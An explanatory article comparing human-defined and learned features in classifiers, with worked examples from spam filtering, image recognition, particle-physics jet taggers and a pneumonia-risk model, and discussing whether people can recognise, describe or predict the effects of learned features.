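# Learned and Human-Defined Features in Classifiers, and Whether People Can Understand the Learned Ones

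## What a feature is, and what it means to understand one

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, or gives it a score for belonging to a class. A spam filter, for example, is a classifier whose inputs are emails and whose classes are "spam" and "legitimate". Other classifiers sort X-ray images, loan applications or the debris of particle collisions. All of these classifiers use features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as how often the word "free" occurs in an email, how old a patient is, or how bright one pixel is.

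A feature can be human-defined, which means a person wrote its definition before training began, or learned, which means the training process found it in data. Learned features often predict better, but they may not match anything a person can name, see or check. Whether people can come to understand them depends a good deal on what "understand" means, and spam filtering is a simple case for working that out.

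### A spam filter with listed features

Early spam filters relied on patterns that people wrote by hand. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, an early study of machine-learned filters, explains that someone had to tune the patterns to each user and keep revising them, which was tedious and took expertise the user might not have. Alternatively, a computer could learn from labelled examples how much each word should count. According to *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), a survey covering the history of email filtering, a filter of this kind far outperformed a hand-picked list of forbidden terms in a comparison from 2000.

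*Spambase* (1999), a public dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, is an example of the input such a filter uses. It represents each of 4,601 emails as 57 numbers. Forty-eight each give the percentage of the email's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order". Six do the same for single characters, and the last three give the average, longest, and total length of unbroken runs of capital letters.

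A linear classifier is the simplest way to turn such numbers into a decision. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a filter has only two features, the percentages of an email's words that are "free" and "george", with weights of +2 and −3. Its constant is −1, and it labels an email as spam when the total is above zero. A 50-word email with one "free" and no "george" has the values 2 and 0, so its total is 2×2 − 1 = 3 and the filter labels it as spam. If one of the other words is "george", the total is 4 − 6 − 1 = −3, so the email is not labeled as spam.

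Training sets the weights using emails whose class is already known. The program starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly scores these emails and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The features stay exactly as people defined them, and anyone can read the result. For example, each extra percentage point of "george" lowers the score by 3 if the other features stay the same. Classifiers using the 57 Spambase features typically get about 7% of emails wrong. If the filter may not lose a single legitimate email, 20–25% of the spam gets through.

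### The same filter with learned features

An email that spells "free" as "fr3e" scores zero on the "free" feature. Someone could add "fr3e" to the list, and then each new variant. A neural network instead starts from the raw input and learns the features as well as the weights during training.

The computer first turns the text into numbers without any judgement about what matters, for instance by using the standard code for each character. Each of the many units in the network's first layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, as a linear classifier does, and then applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Without that function, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, so its units can respond to combinations, and later layers can respond to combinations of combinations. The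 last layer is an ordinary linear classifier, but its inputs are the outputs of the layers below rather than features from a list that somebody wrote, as in the Spambase filter.

At the start, the weights are random and the features are useless. For each labelled email, the program measures the error in the final score, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that error. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error and moves on to the next emails. A unit in an early layer therefore ends up computing whatever helped to reduce errors in the final score. Nobody writes a definition of what the unit computes, and the weights are the only exact one.

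An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent an input. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small embedding for single words, designed to handle misspellings. The system writes up to 16 characters of a word as 24 binary digits each, 384 digits in all, and a few layers condense these into 256 numbers. During training, the program took pairs of variants of the same word, most with random typos, and adjusted the weights so that their embeddings were close together and those of different words were further apart. The embedding of "fr3e" should then be close to that of "free", even though nobody listed that misspelling. The researchers chose the training goal but not what any one of the 256 numbers would measure.

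### How much better the learned features do

Comparing the two kinds of filter takes a common measure, and the usual one is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case, here a spam email, above a random negative one. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, give the recipe for computing it: take every possible pair of one positive and one negative, count 1 if the positive has the higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and divide by the number of pairs. Here it is for three spam emails and two legitimate ones:

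| | Legitimate email, score 0.6 | Legitimate email, score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam email, score 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Spam email, score 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spam email, score 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The six entries add up to 4.5, so the AUC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models. However, Google's machine learning lesson *Classification* recommends it only when the two classes are roughly the same size. When positives are very rare, a classifier can have a high AUC and still give its users an overwhelming number of false alarms.

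Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, tested both kinds of filter on the same 8,749 text messages. The labels record which messages a phone carrier blocked, which is not quite the same as spam. A linear classifier on words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.872. Its features count as human-defined because a person fixed the counting rule, although software filled in a vocabulary of up to 50,000 entries. A neural network that started from the text reached 0.901. This means that, given one blocked and one unblocked message, the network scored the blocked one as more likely to be spam about 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the linear classifier. Both figures may be somewhat too high because near-copies of a message could appear in both the training and the test data.

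The gap is even smaller for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) measured an accuracy of 98.59% for word features and 99.04% for a network. For text like this, using features chosen by a person loses little accuracy.

### Image recognition before and after 2012

A single pixel's brightness, unlike a word, means almost nothing, so researchers spent years designing better features for images by hand. The best known was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe published in its full form in 2004. It finds distinctive points in an image, divides the patch around each one into a small grid, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) takes similar measurements over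 a regular grid that covers a whole window of the image, which suits it to finding objects such as pedestrians. A linear classifier then combined the features in a weighted sum. In 2010, the winner of the first ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in labelling photographs, worked in roughly this way, with SIFT among its features, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

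In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network that had 60 million parameters and took raw pixel values as input. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In the official results, the network's error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The second-placed team, which combined SIFT with several other hand-designed descriptors, had an error of 26.2%. A year later the vast majority of entries were networks of the same type. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model. Birchfield admits that by the time his earlier textbook came out in 2018, after 12 years of work, deep learning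 had "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods".

### Three senses of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a feature may mean that they can recognise it, say what it is, or predict how it will affect the classifier's output. These are separate abilities, and each needs its own test.

Recognition is the least demanding form of understanding, because the person does not have to explain anything. An experimenter shows the person new inputs, asks which have a high value of the feature, and checks the answers against the values the classifier computes.

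A plausible description of a feature is easy to write, whether or not it is right. A fair test therefore needs a second person to sort new inputs using only the description (and a computer, if the description is a formula). If the sorting matches the feature's computed values, the description is good.

The test for prediction involves the classifier as well as the feature. The experimenter proposes a change to an input, such as deleting every exclamation mark from an email, and the person predicts whether the score will rise or fall, and ideally by how much. The experimenter then runs the classifier on the changed input to check the prediction.

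A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most people can recognise a friend's handwriting but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. The hand-designed image features had the opposite problem. In 2012 a team from Oxford summarised each photograph in two lists of about 135,000 numbers each, one derived from SIFT and the other from colour statistics. Each number has an exact formula, but probably nobody could look at a photograph and tell whether the 70,000th number in either list was high or low.

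The word "free" in an email easily passes the first two tests. Whether anyone can predict its effect depends on the classifier. In a linear classifier, the word's weight is how much it changes the score, but in a network the same word may raise the score of one message and lower that of another, depending on the words around it. People can also predict a feature's effect without being able to describe the feature. A spammer who tries hundreds of edits on a filter may learn which ones get a message through without knowing what the filter measures.

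Software that estimates how much each word contributed to a score can help, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi applied several such tools to their two phishing filters. On deliberately altered emails, the word-based filter relied on terms like "click", "account" and "http". The network's evidence was spread across names and ordinary context words, and the two lists of top-ranked features had nothing in common. Ahmed and Pourmoafi treat these lists as supporting evidence, not as proof of how the models reach their decisions. That seems right, since nobody used the lists to predict the effect of a new edit. The result of any of the three tests also depends on who takes it, because an engineer may define a feature in words or units that mean little to the people who work with the classifier.

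### Understanding a feature and judging it valid

The name "george" in the two-feature filter comes from Spambase, where it is a strong sign of legitimate mail, as is the telephone area code 650. This is because the four people who assembled the dataset took the legitimate emails from their own work and personal mail, and one of them was George Forman. Both features pass every test of understanding, since anyone can spot them, say what they are, and predict from a linear classifier's weights what they will do. They would still be bad features in a filter for the general public, because a stranger's legitimate mail rarely mentions George, and a spammer could easily add the name.

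Whether a feature is valid depends on what the classifier is for. In a personal filter for George Forman, "george" is a sensible feature. For a general filter, the UCI Machine Learning Repository advises either hiding such indicators from the classifier or collecting legitimate mail from a much wider range of people. Understanding the features helps here, because a person reading a list of 57 features is likely to notice "george" and question it. A network could learn the same quirk from the same emails and spread it over hundreds of numbers in an embedding, where no one would find it by reading them.

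But people who can read every feature a filter uses may still need to test it on different emails to see how badly those features can fail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested their filters on 275 emails from another collection, which its makers had altered with automated attacks that swap words and characters. Accuracy fell to 64.00% for the word-based filter, whose features people could all read, and to 63.64% for the network, a difference of one email. Most of the errors were false alarms. Of 112 legitimate emails, the word-based filter flagged 78 as phishing and the network flagged 85. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of source and not from the attacks.

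## Particle collisions: physicists' formulas against a network's own features

The 57 features in Spambase are informed guesses about what spam looks like. Particle physicists can instead derive features from a theory that has passed decades of precise tests. If a network trained on raw measurements still outperforms their formulas, it must be using information that the physicists overlooked or chose to leave out.

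The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva produces about 100 billion proton collisions an hour, and on average only about 300 of them yield a Higgs boson. The Higgs boson decays almost immediately, so the detectors record only the lighter particles it decays into. A classifier has to separate the signal (collisions that produced the particle of interest) from the background (collisions that left similar particles without producing it). Physicists usually train the classifier on simulated collisions, because they know which of those are signal.

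Physicists also had a practical reason for summarizing each collision with a few formulas. *Deep Learning and Its Application to LHC Physics* (Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, 2018) explains that no usable equation gives the probability of a full set of measurements under a theory, so physicists estimate it from large numbers of simulated collisions. If 100 simulated collisions are enough to map out one measurement, two measurements together take 100², or 10,000, and 21 take 10⁴². A good formula reduces the number of simulations needed by combining most of the relevant information into one number.

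### The Higgs benchmark

Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, measured how much information physicists' formulas lose. In their simulated signal, a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decays in steps into two W bosons and an ordinary Higgs boson, which decays into two bottom quarks. In the background, two top quarks each decay into a W boson and a bottom quark. Both processes end with two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so they differ only in the particles' energies and directions.

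The W bosons decay too. In the collisions that Baldi and colleagues selected, one W boson turns into an electron or muon plus a neutrino, which escapes the detector, and the other turns into two quarks. Each quark produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Each collision yields 21 measurements. Fifteen are the momentum across the beam and two angles for each of five objects, the electron or muon and four jets. Two more give the size and direction of the momentum that the neutrino carried off, and the last four show whether each jet looks like the product of a bottom quark.

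What distinguishes the two processes is which particles existed briefly along the way. A physicist can check for such a particle by computing its mass from its decay products. If it decayed into B and C, with energies E and momenta p, its "invariant mass" m follows from

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

Momenta have directions, so the angle between B and C matters. Suppose two jets have energies of 100 and 78 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit used for energy, momentum and mass) and fly off at right angles. At these speeds a jet's momentum roughly equals its energy. The first term is 178² = 31,684 and the second is 100² + 78² = 16,084. The difference is 15,600, and its square root is about 125 GeV, the mass of the ordinary Higgs boson. If the same two jets were only 60 degrees apart, the second term would rise to 23,884 and the mass would be about 88 GeV. A linear classifier on the raw measurements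 could not reproduce this calculation, because a weighted sum contains no products of energies and no angles between jets.

Baldi and colleagues used seven features of this kind. Five are the masses of the particles in the signal's decay chain. One of these is computed from the two bottom-quark jets together, and should be about 125 GeV in the signal but usually not in the background. The other two features are masses computed from a jet and the decay products of a W boson, and should match the top quark's mass in the background.

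They then trained a shallow network, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and a deep one, with five layers. They used 11 million simulated collisions, holding back 500,000 of them for testing. The table gives each network's AUC and, in brackets, the expected strength of a discovery with 100 signal and about 1,000 background collisions, in standard deviations (σ). By convention, physicists claim a discovery at 5σ.

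| | 21 measurements | 7 formulas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 0.733 (2.5σ) | 0.777 (3.1σ) | 0.816 (3.7σ) |
| Deep network | 0.880 (4.9σ) | 0.800 (3.6σ) | 0.885 (5.0σ) |

The shallow network scored 0.044 higher on the seven masses given by physicists' formulas than on the 21 measurements used to calculate them, so it had evidently not learned to calculate the masses from the measurements. This was partly because of the network's size. A shallow network with 1,000 units did about equally well on either input (0.788 on the measurements and 0.783 on the masses). The shallow network did better still with both inputs, which means that the measurements contain useful information that the seven masses leave out.

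The deep network scored 0.800 on the physicists' formulas alone, hardly better than the shallow network, because no classifier can recover information that is missing from its input. On the raw measurements it scored 0.880. The difference of 0.08 is the performance lost by using only human-defined features in this task, and it separates a 3.6σ hint from a result very close to a discovery. Depth was essential for this improvement. A shallow network with 10,000 units, and about as many weights as a deep one, reached only 0.790 on the measurements, while deep networks rose from 0.836 with three layers to 0.888 with six.

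Adding the formulas to the measurements raised the deep network's AUC by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had discovered the physicists' insight automatically. That is plausible, but the network could also have learned different features that carry the same information, and AUC can't distinguish the two. They also trained networks to compute the seven masses approximately from the measurements. A shallow network did this almost as well as the best deep one (a mean squared error of 0.089, against 0.081), so most of the deep network's advantage probably comes from something other than computing masses.

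Baldi and colleagues set a shallow network using the physicists' formulas and a deep network using the raw measurements to reject 90% of the background, then looked at which collisions each one passed. The shallow network passed mostly collisions with masses near the values expected for the signal. The deep network also passed collisions whose masses looked more like background. It used something in the raw measurements to classify these as signal, but the comparison doesn't show what.

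### When the formulas cost almost nothing

The second benchmark in the same study had quite different results. Its signal is a pair of particles predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed extension of current theory. Each decays into a W boson and an invisible particle, and the background is an ordinary pair of W bosons. Four particles escape undetected in every signal collision, which is too many for physicists to reconstruct the masses, so they had put a great deal of effort into substitutes. One is the "stransverse mass", which estimates the mass of particles that are produced in pairs and decay partly into invisible ones.

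The best deep network had an AUC of 0.876 on the raw measurements, 0.869 on the physicists' features and 0.879 on both. A shallow network reached 0.867 on the raw measurements. The deep network's AUC was only 0.007 lower with the physicists' features than with the raw measurements, and Baldi and colleagues suggest that physicists have little to gain from inventing more features for this task.

Small differences in AUC can still matter to a physicist. On the raw supersymmetry measurements, replacing the shallow network with a deep one raised the AUC by only 0.005 but raised the expected significance from 6.5σ to 7.5σ. AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas a search for a rare particle depends mostly on how well the classifier does at strict thresholds.

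### Measuring whether two classifiers agree

Seven years after the Higgs benchmark, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried to write a formula for the information a network used beyond what physicists' existing formulas captured. Their classifier was trained to identify single jets produced by W bosons. When a W boson has a lot of momentum, the two quarks from its decay fly so close together that their jets merge into one. The classifier has to distinguish these merged jets from ordinary ones, which come from a single quark or gluon (the particle that carries the strong nuclear force).

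One network took each jet as an image of 32 by 32 cells, in which each cell's brightness is the momentum that landed there. Trained on simulated jets, it had an AUC of 0.9531. Physicists already had six good features for the task. The best of them, the jet's mass, has an AUC of 0.898 on its own, and a small network that combined all six reached 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is tiny, but it is nine times its statistical uncertainty.

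Two classifiers can have the same AUC and make different mistakes, so closing that gap would not show that a formula does what the network does. Faucett and colleagues therefore introduced average decision ordering (ADO), which measures how much two classifiers agree. Like AUC, it uses every pair of one signal jet and one background jet. Each pair counts as 1 if both classifiers put the two jets in the same order and 0 if they put them in opposite orders, whether or not the order is right. ADO is the average over all pairs. An ADO of 1 means that the classifiers make identical decisions, and 0.5 means that their orderings are unrelated. Only the order counts, because rescaling a classifier's scores and moving the threshold to match doesn't change any decisions.

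Here is an example with two signal jets, A and B, and two background jets, C and D:

| Pair | Network's scores | Formula's values | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.9 and 0.6 | 30 and 10 | Yes |
| A and D | 0.9 and 0.1 | 30 and 20 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.4 and 0.6 | 12 and 10 | No |
| B and D | 0.4 and 0.1 | 12 and 20 | No |

The network orders every pair correctly except B and C, and the formula every pair except B and D, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But they order only two of the four pairs the same way, which gives an ADO of 0.5, so the formula can't explain the network.

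### Searching 7,545 formulas

The candidates came from a family called energy flow polynomials, which Thaler had helped devise. The simplest interesting member takes every pair of cells in the jet, multiplies the two cells' shares of the jet's momentum by the distance between them, and adds the results. For a jet with half its momentum in each of two cells 0.6 apart, the value is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because the sum includes the pair in both orders. If one cell has 95% of the momentum and the other 5%, the value falls to 0.057. The formula thus separates jets with two strong clumps from jets with one.

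Other formulas in the family combine more cells and distances. A physicist can draw each one as a diagram, with a dot for every cell in the product and a line for every distance. Faucett and colleagues used 509 diagrams, with five possible exponents for the momentum shares and three for the distances. After removing duplicates, they had 7,545 formulas.

The search then went as follows:

1. Take a random sample of 50 million pairs of a signal jet and a background jet, and keep only the pairs that the image network and the six-feature network order differently.
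2. Calculate all 7,545 formulas for the jets in these disputed pairs, and measure each formula's ADO with the image network.
3. Pick the formula with the highest ADO.
4. Train a new small network on the six old features plus the chosen formula.
5. If the result still falls short, go back to step 1 with the new network in place of the old one.

The best formula from the first round ordered 62% of the disputed pairs the same way as the image network. Adding it as a seventh feature raised the AUC from 0.9504 to 0.9528, which is within the statistical uncertainty of the network's 0.9531, so no further rounds were needed.

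A search guided by agreement with a trained network can work better than one guided by the true labels. Some background jets look exactly like signal, so even a perfect classifier would put some pairs of signal and background jets in the wrong order. A search guided by the labels keeps returning to these pairs. A well-trained network helps by showing which pairs a classifier can get right. When Faucett and colleagues used the labels, starting from only a jet's mass and momentum, the AUC never exceeded 0.951. The search guided by the network reached 0.9528 from the same start.

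### What the seventh formula measures

With z for a cell's share of the momentum and θ for the distance between two cells, the winning formula is

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

where the sum runs over all choices of four cells a, b, c and d. It looks forbidding, but a physicist can work out what it responds to. The distances between a, b and c form a triangle. If all the momentum went in just two directions, at least two corners of the triangle would coincide, one of the distances would be zero and so would the whole product. The formula therefore measures how far a jet departs from a clean two-clump pattern, which is the pattern that a W boson should leave. Squaring the momentum shares gives the most energetic particles more influence, and the square root makes the formula more sensitive to small angles.

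Physicists had not tried it before because they prefer features whose value stays the same when a particle splits into two parallel ones. They can calculate such features reliably from theory. Squared momentum shares break this rule. If a particle with a share of 1 splits into equal halves, its contribution falls from 1² = 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The best formula that obeys the rule ranked 5,531st, and adding it as a seventh feature raised the AUC only to 0.9507. So most of the gap between the physicists' features and the network came from this restriction.

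### Translated or only matched?

The six-feature network had an ADO of 0.971 with the image network before the search, and the ADO was still 0.971 after the seventh formula was added. The two classifiers were now equally accurate, but they still ordered about 3% of pairs differently. If the formula expressed what the image network had learned, adding it should also have made their decisions more similar.

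It is hard to say how much closer the agreement should be. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, would also disagree about some pairs. Faucett and colleagues also trained a network on 488 features, nearly all of them energy flow polynomials. Its AUC of 0.9535 was slightly above the image network's, but its ADO was still only 0.978. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from chance differences between trained networks rather than a hidden physical feature. Faucett and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that the seven features miss some information.

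A more serious problem for the idea of translation is that other formulas scored almost as well as the winner. The third-ranked formula simply counts the cells that contain any momentum, as a proxy for the number of particles in the jet. As a seventh feature, it gave an AUC of 0.9525, compared with the winner's 0.9528. Yet the two formulas have quite different meanings, since one refines the description of W bosons and the other helps to recognise the quark and gluon jets in the background. The search cannot show which of them, if either, resembles a calculation inside the network.

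The run that started from only mass and momentum matched the network's AUC after seven rounds, with an ADO of 0.974, using formulas that have little in common with the physicists' six. The first formulas it selected were sensitive to departures from a single clump, even though the signal has two. People can therefore describe the same network with at least two different sets of readable formulas, each about as accurate as the network itself.

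Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" to mean understanding or approximating how a model gets from input to output, and "explainability" to mean connecting that with existing knowledge of the subject. In their view, explainability depends on interpretability. The seven features connect very well with existing knowledge, but they only approximate the network's decisions without showing how it reaches them. That is enough for many purposes. A physicist who wants a classifier with readable inputs can use the small network and discard the large one, with no measurable loss in AUC. But anyone who has to audit the large network itself still doesn't know what it computes.

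The method also requires people to supply, before the search starts, a large collection of formulas that already mean something to them, and few fields have one. Faucett and colleagues write that they "know of no way to automate this step", and they doubt that anyone should want to, because the choice of formulas gives the result its meaning. A failed search would be hard to interpret, because the network might be using information that none of the formulas capture, or a combination that the list leaves out, such as a ratio of two formulas. Several of the physicists' six features are ratios of this kind. There is no comparable list for photographs or prose, although researchers studying detectors of AI-written text have had a language model describe the learned features instead.

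### What quark and gluon taggers have learned

More recent studies look inside the networks. Many examine ParticleNet, a network that takes a jet as a list of particles and repeatedly combines each particle's numbers with those of its nearest neighbours. A common task is to distinguish jets that started from a quark from those that started from a gluon. Gluon jets tend to be wider and contain more particles because, according to theory, gluons carry a larger "colour charge" (the strong force's counterpart of electric charge) and therefore radiate more.

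Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, studied a small version of ParticleNet that represents each jet by an embedding of 64 numbers. They found the directions in this space along which jets vary most. A classifier given only a jet's position along the first five directions had the same AUC as the full network, 0.902, and the first three gave an AUC above 0.89.

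Physicists have names for much of what these three directions capture. Position along the first rises with the number of particles in the jet and, to a lesser extent, with the variety of particle types. The second tracks how the energy spreads outwards from the jet's centre, and the third tracks how evenly the particles share the momentum. Vent and colleagues also derived compact formulas that approximate the network's output. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried many combinations of known features and tuned some of them to fit the directions as closely as possible. Even a close correlation can miss the part of a direction that helps to separate quarks from gluons. The AUC of 0.902 is for the learned directions, not for the physicists' descriptions of them.

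Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, tested the descriptions more directly. They trained a full-sized ParticleNet on 1.6 million simulated jets and compared it with two classifiers that use only named features. One had the particle count, adjusted for the jet's momentum. The other had six standard features, including the count, the jet's width and how unevenly its particles share the momentum. The AUCs for the least and most energetic jets were:

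| Classifier | Jets of 80–145 GeV | Jets of 340–400 GeV |
|---|---|---|
| Particle count | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| Six standard features | 0.807 | 0.865 |
| ParticleNet | 0.842 | 0.904 |

Counting particles is enough to achieve most of ParticleNet's performance. The six standard features account for only about a third of its lead over the count. This looks worse for human-defined features than the results of Vent and colleagues, but the two studies don't contradict each other. They used different networks and different jets, and Vent and colleagues fitted more elaborate features to their directions than the standard six. The remaining two thirds of ParticleNet's lead, which is still unidentified, may therefore include known physics in combinations that the standard six leave out.

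Budhraja and colleagues also looked at jets whose particle count favors the wrong class by odds of at least two to one. A classifier that used only the count would get all of these wrong, but ParticleNet got 20% to 34% of them right, depending on the type of jet and its energy.

Budhraja and colleagues then tested a prediction, which few studies of learned features do. Since gluon jets are wider, widening a jet should make ParticleNet's output more gluon-like. They moved every particle in a jet slightly outwards from the centre, without changing the number of particles, their momenta or their types. For most jets the output shifted in the predicted direction. The effect was strongest at low and middling particle counts, where it held for 80–90% of jets, but it was weaker when the count already made the jet's class clear. Widening gluon jets by up to half moved about 30% of them into the gluon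 class when their count was ambiguous, but under 10% when it was very low. Physicists can therefore say which way this feature shifts the classifier's output and roughly when it matters, but they cannot propose a change to test for the part of the network's advantage that they have not named.

### Transformers, and explanations that disagree

The Particle Transformer, a newer kind of tagger, compares every particle in a jet with every other using units called attention heads, each of which determines how strongly the particles influence one another. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small Particle Transformer with 16 heads to recognise jets from top quarks, then switched heads off to see which were needed. Six heads alone recovered 97.3% of the full network's AUC.

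That figure overstates how well the six heads perform. The AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs more than doubled, from 2.1% to 4.7%. Eight of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well. Rai and Ganguly accept that their set is not unique, but argue that it is valuable because its heads have distinct roles that the researchers can describe.

A top quark decays into three quarks, so physicists would normally look for three clumps. But when Rai and Ganguly used a linear formula to estimate standard physics features from the network's embeddings, the estimates were more accurate for features that measure two clumps than for those that measure three. They suggest that the network had simplified the task to recognising the W boson that every top quark produces as it decays, which in turn decays into two quarks. A physicist can easily follow this explanation,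 but being able to calculate a feature from an embedding doesn't prove that the network's decision depends on that feature.

Good performance may not require this kind of physics. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) estimated which pairs of particles jointly affect a tagger's output, and checked whether these were the pairs that contribute most to a standard two-particle energy formula. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer and about zero for a plain transformer. The best plain transformer still sorted jets into ten types with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the best Particle Transformer. Part of the difference in correlation may arise because the Particle Transformer receives the distances between particles as an input. The method also tracked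 the plain transformer's responses less accurately, so that model's correlation is less certain. Still, two taggers with nearly the same accuracy seem to use the particles in rather different ways.

Explanations of a tagger also depend on the method used to produce them. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, applied three explanation methods to each of three taggers, including ParticleNet and the Particle Transformer. Each method scores the importance of the successive splittings by which a jet grows from one particle into many. For the Particle Transformer and jets from Higgs bosons, GNNShap assigned nearly all the importance to the energetic splitting that produces the two clumps, while the other two methods spread it across the jet, including low-energy splittings.

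Patel and Ganguly believe that the methods capture different aspects of what the network learned, and they have some evidence that GNNShap's choice of splittings is faithful. Removing the splittings it marked as important sharply reduced the tagger's confidence in Higgs and top jets, while keeping only those splittings left it about the same. For ordinary jets, removing them made little difference, presumably because the evidence is spread over the whole jet. They also report one pattern in ordinary jets, a combination of mass and momentum sharing, that may go beyond the standard features, but it appeared with only one of the three methods and is tentative at best.

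### Features that may belong to the simulation

A network trained on simulated collisions can pick up quirks of the simulation program, much as a spam filter can pick up "george". This is a major reason physicists want names for learned features. If a classifier has seven readable inputs, they can study and calibrate each one separately. Faucett and colleagues recommend first training a deep network to find out how much accuracy is possible, then recovering as much of it as possible with readable features. They would be wary of accepting an opaque classifier for a small improvement.

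A feature that is easy to understand may still be a product of the simulation. The clearest example is the particle count, which is the easiest feature in this field to understand and provides most of the taggers' accuracy. Budhraja and colleagues note that its power to separate quarks from gluons differs considerably between models of how quarks and gluons turn into detectable particles. When Vent and colleagues repeated their analysis with jets from a second simulation program, the main directions in the embedding carried over well, but the AUC was lower.

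## Pneumonia risk: a wrong rule found because the features could be read

Hospital records reflect how doctors treated patients as well as how ill the patients were. In the mid-1990s, this led at least two classifiers to rate pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma.

### Eight models and 14,199 patients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they compared eight models that predict which patients will die. Their data covered 14,199 adults at 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. From more than 250 recorded findings, clinical experts picked 46 that they knew or suspected were linked to death, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. All 46 are human-defined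 features. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One model was logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Another was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. A third learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60.

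Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk, then counted how many of them had died. For every model, when about 30% of the patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those had died. They estimated that they would need about 450,000 cases, on average, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these patients, and that on a second pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The network was a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team considered it too risky and chose logistic regression.

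### Why asthma looked protective

The rule learner had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This rule does not appear in either of the two papers from the 1990s. The account comes from Caruana, who had worked on the original study, and his colleagues.

They report that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

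None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received, so no model could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care. Pneumonia kills 11% of hospital patients overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that it kills 20% of asthmatics who stay at home and 5% of those in intensive care. Hospital records would show only the 5% rate for asthmatics. A model that learned this rate correctly would recommend sending asthmatics home, where 20% of them would die.

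Cooper and colleagues openly state the assumption behind this mistake, which is that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The cleanest test would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but they rule this out as unethical.

The team could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma, for example by removing that feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, they would appear to be at low risk, and the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but it stored the rule in a single weight that people could find and change.

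### A curve for every feature

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount to the score at 30 as at 80, unless someone first divides age into ranges. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, each x is a feature, and each f is a curve the program learns from the data. The left-hand side is the log odds of death. If every curve is a straight line, the formula is ordinary logistic regression.

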